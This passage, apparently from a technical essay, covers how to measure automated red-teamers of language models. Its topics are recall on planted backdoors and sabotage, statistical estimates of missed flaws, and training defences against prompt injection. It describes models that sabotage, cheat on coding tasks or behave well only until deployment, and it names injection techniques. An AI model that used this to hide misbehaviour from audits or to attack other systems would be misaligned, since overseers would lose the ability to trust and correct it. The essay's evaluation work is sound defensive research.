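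The automated agent produced clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs, and it almost always flagged them in its notes on individual conversations. But its overall report and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because the examples were few among thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An evaluator should therefore check whether a missed flaw is absent from the attacker's records or only from its summary.

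Evaluators also have to decide when a discovered flaw matches a planted one. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find planted backdoors, hidden strings that disable a model's safety training. On one model, the planted string scored −7.1 (lower is better for the attacker) and the best team's string scored −7.0, although the two had only a few characters in common. An exact-match rule would have counted the team's string as a miss even though it worked almost as well.

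### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Recall on planted flaws is useful only if the attacker would find natural ones about as easily. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviours they planted may be too easy to detect, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. But they also trained their models to hide the behaviours, and models are not trained to hide most natural flaws. The training method alone made a large difference. With the same 14 behaviours, average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

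A planted flaw can also fail to take hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven passed by showing their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did. If three of the ten flaws in the shop's chatbot never took hold, an attacker that found six has a recall of 6/7, or 86%, instead of 60%.

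The number of flaws in a target can also affect what share of them an attacker finds. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in computer code. Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one flaw each, but 46% in files with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. If AI red-teamers do the same, tests with one planted flaw per target will overstate their recall on targets with many.

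Instead of planting flaws, evaluators can use natural ones that someone has already found. *MobileCybench* (2026) lists 24 such flaws in mobile apps, and the AI agents it tested together found 19, a recall of 79%. These flaws are realistic, but the list leaves out any that nobody has found yet. Those are probably harder to find, so recall on the list is likely higher than recall on all the flaws in the apps.

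### Using the attacker's own record

An attacker's past successes also suggest how much it has yet to find. If almost every recent success uses a familiar technique, the attacker has probably found most of what it can. If many techniques have appeared only once, it can probably find more.

Suppose that 100 successes show 12 techniques, with one technique per success. Four of the techniques appear once, two appear twice and the rest appear more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success shows a new technique is

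*f*₁/*n* = 4/100 = 4%

where *f*₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and *n* is the number of successes. To see why this works, imagine removing one success and asking whether its technique appears among the other 99. For 96 of the 100 successes it does, and for the four single ones it doesn't. Each success would therefore have been new to the others 4% of the time.

Alan Turing developed the idea while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing by treating each of a program's behaviours as a species and each test as a chance to see a new one.

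The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of techniques. If *S* is the number seen so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice, the bias-corrected version is

*S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / [2(*f*₂ + 1)] = 12 + (4 × 3)/(2 × 3) = 14

The attacker has therefore probably missed at least two techniques it could have found. The Chao1 estimate is best treated as a minimum, because extremely rare techniques may not appear in the record.

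Both estimates depend heavily on the techniques seen once or twice, so a few labelling errors can change them a lot. If three of the four techniques seen once were labelling errors, the attacker would have shown nine techniques, with one of them seen once. The Good-Turing estimate would fall to about 1%, and Chao1 from 14 to 9. One-off reports are often the least reliable. Snyk (2026), a security company, ran AI reviewers five times on the same code. Of the 161 reports that did not match its own scanner's, 80 appeared in only one run.

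The estimates also assume that each success is an independent draw from the same pool. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states the guarantees for Good-Turing under this assumption. Adaptive attackers violate it because they learn from their successes. If an attacker follows each new find with two variations, every technique will appear at least three times, so the Good-Turing estimate will be zero even if the attacker is still regularly finding new techniques. An attacker rewarded for novelty can make the estimate too high, because it avoids repeating itself and leaves many techniques with a single success.

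A better approach for adaptive attackers is to restart the attacker several times with its memory cleared and count the number of runs in which each technique appears. Successes within a run may depend on one another, but the runs don't. A version of the formula called Chao2 suits these counts:

*S* + [(*m* − 1)/*m*] × *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1) / [2(*Q*₂ + 1)]

Here *m* is the number of runs, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of techniques that appear in exactly one run and exactly two. If 12 techniques appear across ten runs, five of them in only one run and one of them in exactly two, the estimate is 12 + 0.9 × 20/4, or 16.5.

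Even when runs are independent, the estimate covers only flaws this attacker could find by continuing in the same way. The Good-Turing estimate for an attacker that writes only in English may be near zero even if the shop's chatbot gives its password to anyone who asks in Portuguese.

### Comparing independent attackers

Using a second attacker can reveal flaws outside the first one's reach. Suppose attacker A finds 30 flaws, attacker B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. B found 12 of A's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the flaws in the target, the total is

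30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the attackers found 38 different flaws out of an estimated 50, so about 12 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and a 2015 USENIX column proposed it for computer security. The estimate depends on how the evaluator decides whether two finds are the same flaw. With 15 shared finds instead of 12, the estimated total would be 40, and with 9 it would be 67.

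The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a flaw that A found as one that A missed. In practice, some flaws are easy for any attacker to find, and attackers built on similar models tend to look in the same places. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

The size of this error is visible in a test with a known number of flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI reviewers 265 real changes to software, each containing a known security flaw. GPT-6 Sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives

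202 × 148 / 144 ≈ 208

The two reviewers together found 206 different flaws and missed 59, but an evaluator who didn't know the true total would conclude that they had missed about two.

Using reviewers from several companies helped, but all eight reviewers still missed the same 23 flaws. If their errors had been independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected total of about 0.05 such flaws. Yang and colleagues suggest that the missed flaws may be especially difficult, that the grading may have been too strict or mistaken, or that the models may share training data. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

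An evaluator can't rely on the estimate itself to reveal such a problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the overlap between three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. In one simulation, actions that one log couldn't record were a fifth more likely to be missing from the other logs. The 95% interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly wider than before.

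The evaluator therefore has to judge whether the attackers are independent by looking at how they were built, including their underlying models, training data and lists of techniques. The evaluator can also test both attackers on a target with planted flaws. If the overlap formula gives an estimate of 25 flaws when 40 were planted, it will probably underestimate the number on the real target too.

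### Forecasting rare failures in use

A test can also miss a flaw that rarely appears. If the shop's chatbot reveals its password once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a busy shop may see it within weeks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a small test.

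The estimate starts with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular message produces the unwanted behaviour. Small chances add up over many messages. If 100,000 messages each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The next step is to predict the highest probability in a larger set of messages. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows the same kind of power law as the success rate of Best-of-N, with the number of messages in place of the number of tries. They fit the law to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the highest probability is about 1 in 10,000 among 100 messages and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 messages. Its negative base-10 logarithm has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages, it will be 2.25 at 10,000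 messages and 1.69 at 100,000, which correspond to highest probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some forecasts were far off, so the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it makes a model look safer than it is.

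Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling many full replies. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that the test messages come from the same source as the messages in later use. That may be reasonable for ordinary customers if the developer samples real conversations. It's much less reasonable for criminals who change their approach after each failure, and the researchers did not test that case. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than is needed to go from a small test to billions of messages.

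Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimises its attacks may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and may miss common ones by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. A developer can combine forecasts for ordinary use with an automated red-teamer for deliberate attacks.

### What a failed search shows

How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely the attacker was to succeed if there was a flaw. Suppose an evaluator thinks there's a 30% chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw, and the attacker has a recall of 60% on similar planted flaws. If the attacker finds nothing, the chance falls to

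(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

With a recall of 22%, the average on AuditBench's hardest models, it would fall only to 25%.

A second failed search may provide strong new evidence or none. Suppose that after one failed search, the chance that the model has a flaw the attacker missed is 15%. If the attacker has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in each run, a second failure lowers that to about 6%. But if it always finds the same six of ten planted flaws and always misses the other four, the chance stays at 15%. Recording which planted flaws the attacker finds in each run shows which case it is closer to.

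Good-Turing can also help when no attempt has succeeded. The evaluator sorts every reply into kinds, including the harmless ones. If 1,000 attempts produce five kinds of reply that appear only once, the chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is about 0.5%. A harmful reply would be a new kind, so its chance is at most about 0.5%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this result as an upper bound for software tests that have found no error. The bound applies only if the attempts continue to come from the same source. Even then, 0.5% could still mean 50 harmful replies in the next 10,000 attempts.

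A search may also fail because of its set-up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the material they gave to Petri's auditor and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly it elicited reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks). For one pair of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase to make the test more realistic lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. For another pair, giving it records of the target's earlier behaviour raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of that increase also appeared when the auditor got only a short description of a related benchmark. The target was the same within each comparison, so an evaluator who had tried only the weaker set-up could have concluded that the target rarely cheats.

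Finally, the target may behave differently because it recognises the test. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and the researchers warn that a model that noticed the audit might behave well until deployment. More attempts of the same kind wouldn't expose such a model. Recall on planted flaws would also overstate the attacker's chance of catching it if those flaws appear even when the target recognises the test.

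## Testing whether the attacks help make models safer

Developers often train a model on the attacks that succeeded against its predecessor. Even if those attacks were varied and succeeded often, this training may not make the new model safer, because it may learn only to recognise a few phrases or to refuse anything unusual.

### The matched-training test

The direct test is to train identical copies of one target on equal amounts of data from each attacker, then attack every copy with a method that supplied none of the data. Suppose an evaluator makes four copies of the shop's chatbot. One gets no further training and one trains on 1,000 ordinary conversations with customers. The other two each train on 1,000 successful attacks, paired with the replies the chatbot should have given. Attacker A always poses as the manager, B uses ten pretexts, and C supplies no training data. The results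 might be:

| Copy trained on | Success of A | Success of B | Success of C | Customers' requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80% | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| Ordinary conversations | 78% | 70% | 58% | 95% |
| A's attacks | 4% | 62% | 55% | 94% |
| B's attacks | 25% | 10% | 30% | 92% |

Training on data from A or B protects best against the attacker that produced it, so only the column for C compares the two fairly. Training on A's data lowers C's success rate by 5 points, and training on B's lowers it by 30. Training on ordinary conversations also lowers it by 2 points, so some of the small benefit from A's data may come from further training of any kind. The last column is necessary because a chatbot that refused every message would resist all three attackers.

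C should write new attacks for each copy, since a copy may resist old ones only because it recognises their wording. The evaluator also has to decide whether "equal amounts" means equal numbers of attacks, which tests whose examples are better, or equal spending, which tests which attacker is better value for money. Several training runs per attacker would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

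Researchers have run versions of this test on jailbreaks. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker, had the target write refusals to them, and trained a copy of the target on each attacker's set. They then attacked the copies with a range of methods and averaged the results over three runs. Kwon and colleagues paired every prompt with the same standard refusal, then ran each attacker against copies trained on another attacker's prompts. Lee and colleagues report that models trained on their GFlowNet attacker's prompts resisted other attackers trained with reinforcement learning. A copy trained only on refusals may start refusing harmless requests too, so resistance to attack can't be the only score.

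Evaluators need to measure an agent's usefulness both with and without an attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PromptGuard on an agent built on Qwen3-4B. The filter lowered the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Under attack, however, the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 44.5% to 25.5%, which a test on clean inputs alone would have missed.

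### Training on two templates

The same paper reports a pilot experiment that others cite as a warning against narrow training data. In it, He and colleagues added attacks from RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues' prompt-injection attacker, to a training set of fixed attacks. Most of the added attacks followed two templates. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the combined set, attacks from a family it had not seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

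The experiment can't isolate the effect of the clustered attacks, because the 25.7% is the rate for the model with no defence, not for a copy trained on the fixed attacks alone. The rise is 21 of 420 cases, or 5 percentage points, with a margin of about ±6 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

Most other attacks became less successful. The average success rate over five test families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, although two of those families use templates that were common in the training attacks. The success rate of a genetic search that adapts to the target fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The more obvious damage was to the model's usefulness, as it completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%.

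A later experiment by He et al. comes closer to a matched test. They trained defenders with reinforcement learning, either on fixed attacks or on attacks from their own red-teamer, which is rewarded for unfamiliar strategies. Their full method, RETA, also rewards the defender for completing the user's task and for checking that each action follows from that task.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success of held-out fixed attacks | Success of genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
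|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Red-teamer's attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

The red-teamer's attacks were much better training data than the fixed ones. The genetic search had only 40 cases, so the drop from 50.0% to 17.5% means 7 successes instead of 20, which is still a large difference. But the experiment compares a red-teamer with a fixed list. To choose between two red-teamers, a developer would need to train a separate copy of the model on each one's attacks.

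The last row also shows how much the results depend on the training method. RETA uses the same red-teamer's attacks as the row above it, yet it halves the genetic search's success rate and recovers most of the lost usefulness. An evaluator who used RETA with one red-teamer's attacks and simpler training with another's would mostly be comparing the training methods.

### How much variety contributes

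In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Mahavir Dabas and colleagues broke jailbreak attacks down into reusable skills and found that later attacks often recombine skills from earlier ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Dabas and colleagues also found that robustness to unseen attacks grows with the range of skills in the training data, even when the amount of data stays the same. Keeping the amount fixed is important because a more varied set of attacks is often larger too.

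He and colleagues turned this idea into the reward for their red-teamer. One language model describes the strategy behind each new attack, and another scores from 1 to 5 how fully a dictionary of earlier strategies explains it. The reward for variety is

1 − (score − 1)/4

so an attack that scores 2 earns 0.75 and a fully explained one earns nothing.

They ran RL-Hammer with and without the reward for five phases of 50 training steps each. They then trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on an unseen attack family. The unseen attacks' success rate rose from 20.0% in the first phase to 25.0% in the last without the reward, but fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with it.

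The trend favours the reward, but the first defender trained without it was already as robust as the last one trained with it. A developer who stopped after one phase would have done better without the reward. Repeated runs would show whether training with the reward started poorly by chance.

Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can sometimes protect it against other kinds. SecAlign, a defence that trains on two simple kinds of injection, resisted stronger unseen attacks in its developers' tests. With its successor, Meta-SecAlign, six adaptive attackers had an average success rate of 12.5% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 32.1% on the undefended model. But Damianakis and Psounis note that other adaptive attackers have reached success rates of at least 95% against Meta-SecAlign.

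Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in its tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation. The final attacks in a matched test should therefore use different routes to the target as well as different techniques.

### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the most prominent model trained on attacks from an automated red-teamer, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole agentic coding domain. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 defended successfully more than 50% of the time on these tests, and 89% of the time on the test where it did best.

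These are demanding tests, since the held-out attacks were stronger than those in training. They also leave considerable room for failure, because on the hardest of them nearly half the attacks may still have worked. (Grading errors and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score on some of these tests.)

GPT-Red then generated new attacks against successive OpenAI models in the IPI Arena scenarios, and fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. Although the scenarios were held out, GPT-Red had also supplied training data. If GPT-Red never tries a certain technique, GPT-5.6 gets no practice at resisting it, and the test can't reveal any weakness to it. The shop example has the same problem. The copy trained on A's attacks looks safe when A tests it, because A succeeds only 4% of the time, but C still succeeds 55% of the time.

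The 4% is also an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red could break with repeated attempts may be much higher.

GPT-5.6 also resisted the stored human attacks from the original contest, which are independent of GPT-Red. But people wrote those attacks for older models, and Kurakin's team found that they rarely work on Google's recent Gemini models either. GPT-5.6's nearly perfect score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-Red's data made it more resistant. Testing GPT-5.6 against new human attacks would be much more informative.

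Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6, which was trained with GPT-Red, with GPT-5.1, which had no training on attacks from strong automated red-teamers. On attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, the rate of successful defence rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red favours this class of attack, so its training data probably explains much of the gain. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published results for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red.

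A smaller experiment in the same paper is better controlled. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model as the defender against each of three attackers: a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker that could practise on the defender, and an attacker that learned alongside it. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender. However, most of the test attacks also came from trained attackers, which may have favoured that defender.

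It is harder to check whether the models remain useful. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it gives no figures. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports, also without figures, that training on automated attacks made Gemini 2.5 more robust without significantly affecting normal tasks.

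### The untested value of AutoPI's coverage

AutoPI succeeded with more techniques than competing methods did, which makes its attacks promising training data. But Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on them, and left a comparison with matched training budgets to future work.

Wide coverage might not help, for several reasons. A technique counts as covered after one success, but a model may learn little from a single example. AutoPI's successful attacks are also short. Those from its sweep of the list have a median length of 31 words, compared with 219 for Climbing the Hill. A model trained on short attacks that each use one technique might learn each technique well, or it might be unprepared for longer attacks that combine several. Most of AutoPI's successes are also against Qwen3.6-35B, so a stronger model may already resist them and learn little from them.

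In the published results, six of the 34 techniques appear only among AutoPI's successes, including encoding the instruction, switching languages and using a fictional frame. To test whether this wider coverage helps training, an evaluator could train one copy of Qwen3.6-35B on AutoPI's attacks and another on the same number from Climbing the Hill, then have a new attacker use all 34 techniques on both. If coverage matters, the copy trained on AutoPI's attacks should resist those six techniques better than the other copy does, and resist the rest at least as well. If both copies resist the six equally well, the narrower data generalised and AutoPI's extra coverage added little.

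### Whether attackers rank targets alike

Developers also use automated red-teamers to decide which of several models or defences is safest. If two very different red-teamers produce the same ranking, it is less likely to reflect the kinds of attack that one of them tends to use.

He et al. ran six adaptive attackers against nine versions of Qwen3-4B, one undefended and eight with different defences. The table shows two of the attackers and six of the versions. The Strategy attacker evolves a population of rewritten injections.

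| Defence | Fixed attacks, average | TAP | Strategy | Six adaptive attackers, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 25.0% | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 20.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

PIGuard ranks second of the nine versions against fixed attacks but last against adaptive ones, where it does slightly worse than no defence. DataSentinel looks strong against TAP but useless against Strategy. Across all nine versions, Kendall's tau is about 0.5 between the TAP and Strategy rankings, and also between the rankings based on the fixed and adaptive averages. RETA is the hardest to break for all six adaptive attackers, so the rankings differ mostly in the middle.

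Small samples explain some of that disagreement. Each adaptive attacker had 40 cases, so one success changes its rate by 2.5 percentage points. The attackers may also have been too weak to rank the targets well. The researchers chose cases where a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model, yet no adaptive attacker succeeded on more than 23 of the 40 against that model.

The choice of attackers can change which defence looks better. On Llama 3.1 8B, RETA has a lower average attack success rate than Meta-SecAlign, 3.75% against 5.0%. Without the genetic search, Meta-SecAlign would have the lower average, 2.0% against 3.5%. A real attacker can use whichever method works best, so it is more cautious to compare defences by the highest success rate against each than by the average. By that measure RETA is clearly better, at 5% against 20%.

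An attack set that hardly ever succeeds can't rank models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's August update, four successive ChatGPT models resisted between 99.8% and 100% of known injections delivered through connected apps. GPT-Red does separate OpenAI's recent models, but OpenAI trained the later ones on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. GPT-Red's ranking will therefore favour those models over any that never trained on such attacks, including other companies' models.

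### Agreement with failures in use

Even if every attacker produces the same ranking of models, that ranking may not match how often the models fail in practice. The same OpenAI report describes a possible case, in which simulated users held long, adversarial conversations with successive models about subjects such as self-harm. The share of replies on self-harm that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users, and it is still investigating the difference.

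The simulation may have exaggerated the problem, because its designers built it around cases that earlier models handled badly. The live experiment may also have missed a real increase. Suppose one relevant conversation in 10,000 contains a bad reply with the old model and three in 10,000 with the new one. A reliable test would then need about 78,500 relevant conversations with each model, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing attackers. It would also need a way to recognise the bad replies.

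A developer could check an attacker against real use by recording its ranking of several models before release and later comparing that ranking with confirmed failures per million conversations. The comparison has to allow for differences in how people use each model, since a model with access to email will face more prompt injections than one that only chats. It will also miss attacks nobody noticed. Two unrelated rankings of three models have a one in six chance of matching exactly, so a developer would need many releases before agreement was good evidence that the attacker's rankings predict real failures.

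The developer could get an answer sooner by comparing the kinds of failure the attacker found before release with those users report afterward. If users report 20 distinct failures and the attacker had already found 12 of them, it anticipated 60%. The developer could use the other eight to decide where to extend the search.
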